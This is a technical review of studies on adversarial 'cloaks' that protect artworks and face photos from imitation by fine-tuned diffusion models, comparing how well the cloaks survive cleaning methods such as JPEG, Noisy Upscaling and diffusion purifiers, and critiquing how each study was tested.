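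A surviving pattern also has to harm the mimic's model, and there is little evidence that this one does. Fardin and colleagues tested four face photographs and trained no model on them. They measured only Stable Diffusion's error in predicting noise, assuming that a higher error means better protection. The new cloak scored higher than PhotoGuard at all nine compression settings, with 0.30 against 0.17 at quality 75. But uncloaked photographs scored anywhere from 0.12 to 0.24 with no clear trend, and PhotoGuard scored below them at five of the nine settings. This error is a poor measure of PhotoGuard's effect because the version tested misleads the encoder, while the new cloak raises the error directly. They describe the work as a proof of concept and plan a test with real fine-tuning.

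### Making the cloak look less like noise

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, start from an ideal cleaner instead of a list of real ones. This cleaner would search every picture within the perturbation budget of the cloaked one and choose the most natural. The original is always among the candidates, so if the cloaked picture looks less natural than the original, the cleaner can recover the original or find something more natural. A cloak is safe from such a cleaner only if it leaves the picture at least as natural as before.

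Nobody can measure naturalness exactly, so BlurGuard uses the power spectrum as a stand-in. In ordinary photographs the power falls steadily from coarse detail to fine. Earlier cloaks add a clear excess at the fine end even when people can't see them, and cleaning methods remove that excess easily. The program works in three steps:

1. Divide the picture into regions, about five on average, with a segmentation model.
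2. Add random noise, blur it separately in each region, and adjust the strength of each blur until the spectrum is close to the original's.
3. Fix those blur strengths and compute the cloak through them, minimising

encoder loss + 10 × the largest value, over all scales, of |log(power after cloaking ÷ power before)|.

The encoder loss is PhotoGuard's. The blur applies only to the cloak, so the picture stays sharp.

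Kim and colleagues tested the cloak, with a budget of 16/255, on 80 photographs that Stable Diffusion 1.4 then edited. They used seven kinds of cleaning: JPEG, JPEG followed by upscaling, Noisy Upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure, GrIDPure and PDM-Pure. The test was unusually demanding because the program had not simulated any of them. In the table, FID measures how much the edits differ from edits of the uncloaked photographs, so a higher FID means more protection.

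| Cloak | Visible change (LPIPS) | FID before cleaning | Lowest FID after cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.34 | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM (an early denoiser cloak) | 0.36 | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 0.35 | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| BlurGuard | 0.21 | 116 | 108 | 93% |

The 93% is the paper's most striking result, but it depends on BlurGuard having disrupted the edits much less than the others did before cleaning. After cleaning, its lead over AdvDM was about 10%, which is still a real gain because the cloak was also less visible. Using the same blurring with Mist's objective gave a larger gain, raising Mist's lowest FID from 91 to 138 with almost no change in visibility.

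The FID figures also come from a milder test than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues say that they take the worst result for the cloak on each picture, but the FID in the table is for whichever cleaning method worked best on the whole set. Their other scores do use the best cleaning for each picture. By LPIPS, edits of BlurGuard pictures were then 0.32 away from edits of the uncloaked pictures, compared with 0.30 for AdvDM and Mist. Choosing the best cleaning for each picture required the uncloaked edits, which a mimic would not have, so in that respect the test is harder on the cloaks than a real attack would be.

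Several kinds of cleaning seemed to strengthen BlurGuard. For example, its FID rose from 116 to 149 after PDM-Pure. The cloak may interact badly with the purifier, but PDM-Pure also damaged uncloaked photographs in tests by Styborski and colleagues. Kim and colleagues didn't clean uncloaked photographs in the same way, so some of the apparent protection may be damage from the cleaning.

The test closest to copying an artist used textual inversion on paintings by the five historical artists from Hönig and colleagues' study. A higher FID means the cloak survived better, and the worst-case FID was 194 for Mist, 182 for BlurGuard and 170 for Glaze. The cloaks with higher scores were also more visible, with a visible change of 0.24 for Mist, 0.15 for BlurGuard and 0.14 for Glaze. BlurGuard therefore did slightly better than Glaze at about the same visibility.

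### Aiming at a different part of the model

A cloak might also last longer if it disturbed a more basic part of the generator. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (2025), by Xu, Kamath and colleagues, targets the middle block of the denoiser, where the network holds a condensed representation of what a picture shows. Its method, HAAD, alternates between fine-tuning only that block and adjusting the pixels to raise the training error. A smaller version, HAAD-KV, fine-tunes only the weights that connect the block to the caption, about 5 million instead of 97 million. The limit on pixel changes is 4/255, half of what most tools use.

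The program doesn't simulate any cleaning. Xu and colleagues cleaned cloaked face photographs with fairly mild noise, blurring, JPEG, resizing and upscaling, and HAAD-KV beat its rivals in most cases. One of their two scores rates the quality of the generated pictures, and they treat a higher score as stronger protection. Heavy JPEG compression raised HAAD-KV's score from 31.8 to 39.6 and also raised every rival's, so damage from compression was being counted as protection.

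Xu and colleagues also tried two stronger cleaning methods, Noisy Upscaling and IMPRESS. The generated pictures' similarity to the real person was 83.1 without a cloak and 71.9 with HAAD-KV. Noisy Upscaling brought it back to 77.6 and IMPRESS to 74.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection withstands both, but Noisy Upscaling recovered about half of the lost similarity. The rest of the loss may be due to the cleaning itself, because they give no figure for uncloaked photographs after the same cleaning. If Noisy Upscaling lowered the similarity for uncloaked photographs to 79, the cloak would account for a loss of only 1.4 points after cleaning, compared with 11.2 before.

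### Attacking the cleaning model

The most direct way to make a cloak survive a diffusion purifier is to compute it through the whole purifier. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* explains why this is hard. Tracking only five steps of a small purifier took up to 25 gigabytes of memory, not counting fine-tuning, and a real purifier runs for longer. The purifier's output is also random. Purifying a picture and its cloaked version 100 times each gave results that differed from one another far more than the two starting pictures did.

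Their tool, AntiPure, leaves the mimic's model alone and tries to make the purifier spoil the picture. It looks for the change δ that maximises the gap between the cloaked picture and its cleaned version. In practice, the program raises a sum of three quantities:

- the purifier's error in predicting noise;
- the amount of fine detail in the purifier's estimate of the clean picture;
- the similarity between its noise predictions when it receives the right noise strength and when it receives a wrong one.

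A purifier is harder to attack than Stable Diffusion. One that works on pixels has no encoder to mislead, and cloaked pictures can't corrupt its weights because it doesn't train on them. It also keeps the picture's large shapes, so the researchers hope to cause visible flaws in its output rather than make the face unrecognisable.

The AntiPure paper tested its cloak on photographs of 100 people with a budget of 16/255, cleaned the pictures with GrIDPure, and trained Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth. On one of the two sets of faces, the generated pictures scored 0.61 for likeness to the real person with AntiPure and 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth. The score was 0.69 when the training photographs were neither cloaked nor cleaned. The face detector still found about nine in ten of the generated faces. These effects are small, and again the paper gives no result for uncloaked photographs after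 cleaning.

In a further test, AntiPure worked better the more the researchers cleaned the pictures. Its FID was 54 after 10 passes and 78 after 40, against 37 for the untouched photographs, while Anti-DreamBooth's fell from 125 to 77. A mimic facing AntiPure would do better to clean lightly, and could also use a method without a purifier, such as JPEG. AntiPure's developers describe it as a complement to other cloaks, but two cloaks on one picture would have to share the same limit on how much the picture can be changed. The developers also assume that the owner has full access to the purifier.

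Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StyleGuard*, attack the generator and the cleaner together. Their program minimises a weighted sum of three terms, within a budget of 8/255. One pushes up the generator's training error. Another adds noise to the cloaked picture, as a cleaner would, and pushes up a cleaning model's error in predicting that noise. The program does this at a single random stage of the cleaning, which avoids the memory problem. The third, which carries ten times the weight of the others, concerns style:

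‖μ − μₜ‖² + ‖σ − σₜ‖² − ‖μ − μₒ‖² − ‖σ − σₒ‖²,

where μ and σ are the average and spread of an encoder's features for the cloaked picture, the subscript t marks a picture in another style, and o marks the original. Cropping or resizing changes these whole-picture statistics less than it changes a fine pattern, so a cloak built on them should be sturdier.

The test used 40 artists and DreamBooth. The table gives the share of generated pictures that, by an automatic measure, resembled the output of a model trained on uncloaked art. A lower share means stronger protection.

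| Cloak | No cleaning | Cropping and resizing | Noise | Diffusion purification | Noisy Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% | 62% | 68% | 60% |
| Glaze (rebuilt from its paper) | 15% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Mist | 0% | 46% | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 5% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| MetaCloak | 5% | 20% | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| StyleGuard without the cleaner term | 1% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
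| StyleGuard | 0% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The top row is a control, which most of these studies lack, and it shows that cleaning did little harm to uncloaked art. MetaCloak, whose program simulates cropping but not noise, held up fairly well against both. It lost much more of its protection to Noisy Upscaling, while StyleGuard lost almost none.

In the table, the cloak survived Noisy Upscaling nearly as well without the cleaner term, at 10%, although Li and colleagues credit that term for the improvement and their example pictures support them. Anti-DreamBooth, which also raises the generator's error, is at 50%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the style term and from computing the cloak against several generators at once.

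The cleaning models in the test differed from those in the program, which is good practice. But the test upscaler may have been easy to defeat. The program simulated an upscaler that receives a small copy of the picture as pixels, while the test used one that works only from the latent. If the cloak has already shifted the latent, that upscaler starts with distorted input. Li and colleagues also tried a commercial upscaler on Van Gogh's paintings. Imitations made from the cleaned paintings came closer to his style than those made from cloaked paintings without cleaning, though not as close as those made from uncloaked art. Li and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGuard is weaker against commercial upscalers and against LoRA.

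Pleimling and colleagues had much less success when they built their own denoiser into a cloak. The protection survived cleaning on only 17% of the images. Knowing the cleaning model in advance is about the best an owner could hope for, so the result is discouraging for owners who have to guess.

### How hard the tests were

The five groups chose very different opponents for their cloaks:

| Cloak | Budget | Cleaning in the program | Other cleaning in the test | Uncloaked pictures cleaned too |
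|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak-JPEG | 8/255 | JPEG, blurring, flipping, cropping | none | yes |
| BlurGuard | 16/255 | none | seven methods | no |
| HAAD | 4/255 | none | mild processing, Noisy Upscaling, IMPRESS | no |
| AntiPure | 16/255 | a diffusion purifier | cropping, rotation | no |
| StyleGuard | 8/255 | random transformations, two purifiers, one upscaler | another purifier and two other upscalers | yes |

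BlurGuard faced the widest range of cleaning, and StyleGuard had the best controls on art. A much stronger test would combine the two by trying several unfamiliar kinds of cleaning, taking the best result for each picture, and treating uncloaked art the same way. Only StyleGuard reports human ratings of imitations made after cleaning. Five raters compared ten pairs for each combination of cloak and treatment, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a moderate one.

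### What a cloak has to give up

An image owner wants a cloak that is barely visible, works on future models, and survives future cleaning methods, but meeting any one of these goals makes the others harder to meet.

Visibility is the easiest drawback to measure. When Kim and colleagues dropped BlurGuard's spectrum term but kept the blurring, the cloak survived cleaning slightly better, with the lowest FID rising from 108 to 114, but the picture's structural similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Halving the budget to 8/255 reduced the lowest FID to 84, almost the same as AdvDM's 83, although BlurGuard was still less visible than AdvDM. HAAD has the same trade-off. At 4/255 the change is hard to see, but a face detector still found a face in 90% of the pictures from one fine-tuned model. At 16/255 the generated faces were almost unrecognisable, but Xu and colleagues say that people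 can easily see larger changes. Only about a third of the artists in the Glaze survey would accept visible changes, so most would probably reject the larger budgets.

Computing time is another drawback. StyleGuard takes about 20 minutes per picture on eight powerful graphics cards, or about 100 hours for a portfolio of 300 pictures. BlurGuard takes about half a minute per picture on one data-centre card.

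Cloaks still protect images from models they weren't computed against if those models are similar to the original. When Li and colleagues computed StyleGuard against one of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which are all old and similar, and tested it on the other two, it kept 89% to 97% of its FID. The BlurGuard paper tested cloaks from version 1.4 on FLUX.1, a newer model with a different design. After cleaning, BlurGuard's lead over PhotoGuard shrank from 16 points of FID to less than 2. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Mist did slightly better than BlurGuard.

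It is hardest to make a cloak survive unknown cleaning methods, because the mimic can choose one that the owner's program did not simulate. BlurGuard doesn't depend on simulating particular methods, but it matches only the power spectrum of natural images, which is a small part of looking natural. A diffusion model has also learned how detail is arranged in ordinary pictures, so it may still be able to remove the cloak.

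The reasoning behind BlurGuard and Liu and Wei's analysis of purifiers both suggest that a cloak that survived every good purifier would have to turn the artwork into a slightly different but equally believable one, with brushstrokes or colours that the artist might have chosen but didn't. People might not notice the change, but it would alter the work itself instead of adding noise on top, and many artists would probably object to that more than to a faint texture.

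Even such a cloak might leave a regular trace that a learned remover like LightShed could detect, if the cloak came from a public program, and BlurGuard's code is already public. None of the five groups tested its cloak against a learned remover or a general image-editing model used to clean the image.

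## Why does the answer differ from one picture to the next?

Most of the results so far are averages over many pictures, so they don't show how well a cloak protects a particular one. The independent test on artists' images found that, after Noisy Upscaling, Glaze kept most of its effect on imitation quality for one living artist and almost none for another. The test included only ten artists, too few to explain the difference.

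In a much larger experiment, Kang and colleagues cloaked each of 300 artworks in 54 ways, using six cloaking methods at nine budgets from 2/255 to 18/255. The methods include PhotoGuard, StyleGuard and the early denoiser cloak AdvDM, but not Glaze or Mist. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on each cloaked picture, so each result is for a single artwork.

### Scoring one artwork

The protection score compares three models. One trained on the original artwork, one trained on the cloaked version, and the third is the base model with no extra training. Each draws 20 images from the same prompts, and a program measures how similar their style is to the artwork's. Then

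score = (S_original − S_cloaked) / (S_original − S_base),

where each S is one model's average similarity, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. If the three similarities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, so the cloak has removed half of what the model would have learned about the style. This puts an artist whom the base model already half knows on the same scale as an unknown one.

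Kang and colleagues used two style measures. CSD comes from a network trained on pictures with style labels, and ArtSim from one trained to recognise artists and periods. They also used CLIP-IQA, which measures image quality.

The study's five raters set two thresholds, and the pass mark is the lower one, the score at which about half of the imitations were useless to a mimic. They chose it from examples in 20 bands of the score, without knowing which cloak had produced them. The median choice for CSD was 0.40, but individual choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, so an artwork scoring 0.45 would pass for some raters and fail for others. The pass rate is the share of artworks that reach the pass mark.

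### The same cloak on different artworks

Fine-tuning is partly random, so fine-tuning on the same picture produces a slightly different model each time. Kang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and found that scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between seeds. The variation between artworks was larger for every method, budget and score.

A cloak with a fixed per-pixel budget is easier to see on some pictures than on others, but this seems to explain only a small part of the spread in scores. Among artworks with the same LPIPS, the spread was only 10% to 19% smaller. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible cloaks made by the same method scored 0.95 and 0.02.

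An artwork that was hard to protect with one cloak also tended to be hard to protect with the others. For each cloak, Kang and colleagues sorted the artworks into four groups by their scores under the other five, and the groups' scores under that cloak nearly always followed the same order. After they removed each cloak's average score, a single number per artwork accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

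Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, tested PhotoGuard on 20 artworks and found that it made no difference to some of them. They concluded that the average result might be "a meaningless metric" for an actual user.

The differences could also come from the generator. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods and found that results varied widely between sets of face photographs. They attribute this more to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training pictures than to the cloaks. Their evidence is that, with uncloaked photographs, better training pictures gave better output. The score that Kang and colleagues use accounts for some of this sensitivity because it compares each cloaked artwork with its own original, but large differences remain.

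### What cleaning does to the spread

A picture that is hard to protect with one cloak is largely hard to protect with others, so one short trial can predict how well other cloaks will work. Kang and colleagues' tool, PATINA, puts a trial cloak on an artwork, takes measurements and predicts the score for every method and budget. It then picks the weakest cloak that should pass, or warns the artist if it predicts that none will.

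Without cleaning, at an average LPIPS of 0.15, 96% of artworks passed on CSD with PATINA's choices, compared with 82% with a single cloak for all of them. But JPEG compression removes weak cloaks first, and PATINA gives weak cloaks to the easy artworks. In tests on 100 artworks with three of the methods, 55% passed with PATINA's choices after JPEG compression at quality 75, compared with 64% with a single cloak.

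PATINA recovered when Kang and colleagues retrained it on scores measured after JPEG and allowed more visible cloaks, with an average LPIPS of 0.20. They ran Noisy Upscaling on cloaks at the full 18/255, more than twice the usual 8/255. These are the shares of artworks that passed:

| Cleaning and choice of cloak | CSD | ArtSim | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, one cloak for all | 79% | 67% | 63% |
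| JPEG, cloak chosen for each artwork | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| Noisy Upscaling, best single method | 54% | 47% | 55% |
| Noisy Upscaling, artworks without a warning | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| Noisy Upscaling, artworks with a warning | 33% | 31% | 41% |

On CSD, PATINA gave a warning for 48% of the artworks after Noisy Upscaling. Combining the last two rows in those proportions gives an overall pass rate of about 54%, the same as for the best single method. Choosing a method for each artwork therefore did not raise the pass rate against this kind of cleaning, and the warning was the only benefit. The warning is a rough guide, since a third of the artworks with one passed anyway and a quarter of those without one failed.

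The warning also depends on knowing how the mimic will clean the picture, because PATINA was trained on artworks that had gone through Noisy Upscaling. A mimic who uses another method may succeed with different artworks.

Even the 54% may overstate how well the cloaks work. Kang and colleagues don't mention cleaning the uncloaked originals in the same way, so a picture could count as protected because Noisy Upscaling spoiled its brushwork. This would matter most for finely detailed art.

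### Texture, frequency and flat colour

The clearest evidence concerns texture, which Kang and colleagues measured by each artwork's JPEG file size, since files grow with the amount of fine detail. Averaged over all 54 cloaks, scores were lower for the quarter of artworks with the most complex texture than for the quarter with the simplest, by 0.17 on CSD, 0.20 on ArtSim and 0.10 on CLIP-IQA. The gap was nearly the same within each of the three collections that supplied the artworks, so it doesn't simply reflect where the pictures came from.

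A likely reason is that a change of 8 levels dominates the fine detail of a clear sky but adds little to a surface full of brushmarks.

The evidence that frequency content matters is less direct. PATINA measures how quickly a picture's power falls from coarse detail to fine, and how much of that power is in coarse detail. Kang and colleagues don't report how well these measurements predict protection by themselves, but they do report how well groups of measurements predict the CSD score. Predicting the average score for every artwork gives a typical error of 0.213, while using an actual fine-tuning run gives 0.153, which is about the best possible. Measurements of the uncloaked artwork, including its texture, frequencies and colour, reduce the error to 0.186, a little under half of the possible gain.

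Measurements of the cloaked picture help predict much of the remaining variation. The most useful group comes from partly covering the picture with noise and having a generator redraw it. If the redrawn picture loses the artist's style, fine-tuning on the cloaked picture will probably also fail to reproduce it.

Flat colour is harder to assess because the evidence conflicts. If simple texture makes a picture easy to cloak, flat designs should be easy. But OmniStyle, the hardest of the three collections, contains more flat designs and modern digital art than the paintings in WikiArt. Its 50 pictures averaged 0.478 on CSD, against 0.567 for WikiArt, and correcting for texture barely narrowed the gap. Kang and colleagues suspect that the kind of image is part of the reason, but they didn't label which pictures were flat, and the collections differ in other ways.

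People also notice noise more easily in the smooth areas of flat art. The Glaze website warns that Glaze's changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. An artist who draws cartoons may therefore have to accept a more visible cloak, and the Glaze team's note on Noisy Upscaling says that this method removes the cloak most easily from flat styles.

A richly textured painting is harder to cloak, but cleaning may also damage the painting more. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of texture only on uncleaned pictures, so we can't tell from their results which of these opposing effects is stronger.

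The answer also depends on the cloak's design. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents FastProtect, an encoder cloak that pushes pictures towards a patterned target. In its examples, a target with little repetition protected a picture with simple texture but failed on a complex one, while a highly repetitive target did the reverse. Some artworks may therefore be hard to protect only with a particular target.

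The independent test suggested another cause: cleaning works worst on styles the model already imitates poorly. Kang and colleagues checked whether poor imitation also makes a cloak look strong on uncleaned art. When they grouped artworks by how much the model learned from the originals, the average score differed by at most 0.09 between groups, and the artworks it learned least from were never the easiest to protect. Poor imitation affects their score less than it affects a side-by-side vote, because they divide the score by how much the model learned from the original.

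### Averages that disagree

In *StyleProtect*, Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025) compared six cloaks after JPEG compression at quality 75 and after a blur. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on three to five works by each of 30 well-known artists. Their cloak, also called StyleProtect, targets the denoiser layers that respond most to words describing a style. The last three columns show the average CSD similarity between the imitations and the artist's work, so a lower figure means stronger protection.

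| Cloak | Visible change (LPIPS) | No cleaning | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.28 | – | – |
| StyleProtect | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Mist | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CAAT (targets the caption layers) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Glaze | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

JPEG compression raised some figures and lowered others, by at most 0.05, which seems to show that mild compression does little. But by the same measure, imitations were better with four of the six cloaks than with uncloaked art, which is hard to believe and suggests that something other than the cloaks causes many of the differences.

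The blur is also suspiciously weak. Tang and colleagues give its width as σ = 0.05. If that is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel gets a weight of about e⁻²⁰⁰, and the picture doesn't change at all. The differences of up to 0.03 between the blur column and the uncleaned column would then be due to chance, and most of the changes after JPEG are hardly larger.

A later test reverses part of the ranking. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CSD similarity, without cleaning, on works by 20 artists. PhotoGuard was the weakest cloak in the StyleProtect comparison, but here it was the strongest of the existing cloaks, with a similarity of 0.25 against 0.38 for uncloaked art. Park and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 12/255 and fine-tuned with LoRA, whereas Tang and colleagues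 kept each tool's default settings.

### What one artist can't see

Even an accurate average doesn't show which pictures are at risk. In the PATINA experiment, a single cloak that protected 82% of all artworks on CSD failed on 48% of the hardest quarter. The easiest fifth got a stronger cloak than they needed, with an average LPIPS of 0.244, when PATINA could protect them at 0.166.

Posting many pictures may not make protection more consistent. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 20 portfolios, each with four or five works by one artist or in one style. If how hard a picture is to protect varied independently from one picture to the next, results for portfolios of five should vary less than half as much as results for single artworks. The portfolio results varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.239 on CSD against 0.220 for single artworks. Twenty portfolios is a small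 sample, but the result suggests that the difficulty depends largely on the artist's style, so a cloak may fail on nearly everything one person has made.

An artist could test a cloak by fine-tuning a model on the cloaked images, but this takes a graphics card and more computing than the cloaking. A single run can also be misleading, because on CSD an artwork passed with one random seed and failed with another in about 10% of cases.

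All of these tests used older generators, and none fine-tuned a newer model such as FLUX or Qwen-Image, which uses a different kind of network and often a different training objective. Kang and colleagues found a similar spread between artworks with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but only without cleaning, and Tang and colleagues tested only version 1.5. Kang and colleagues leave open whether the same artworks would be hard to protect with these newer models. Some recent image-editing models also copy directly from a reference picture without fine-tuning, and they often get past cloaks designed for earlier models.
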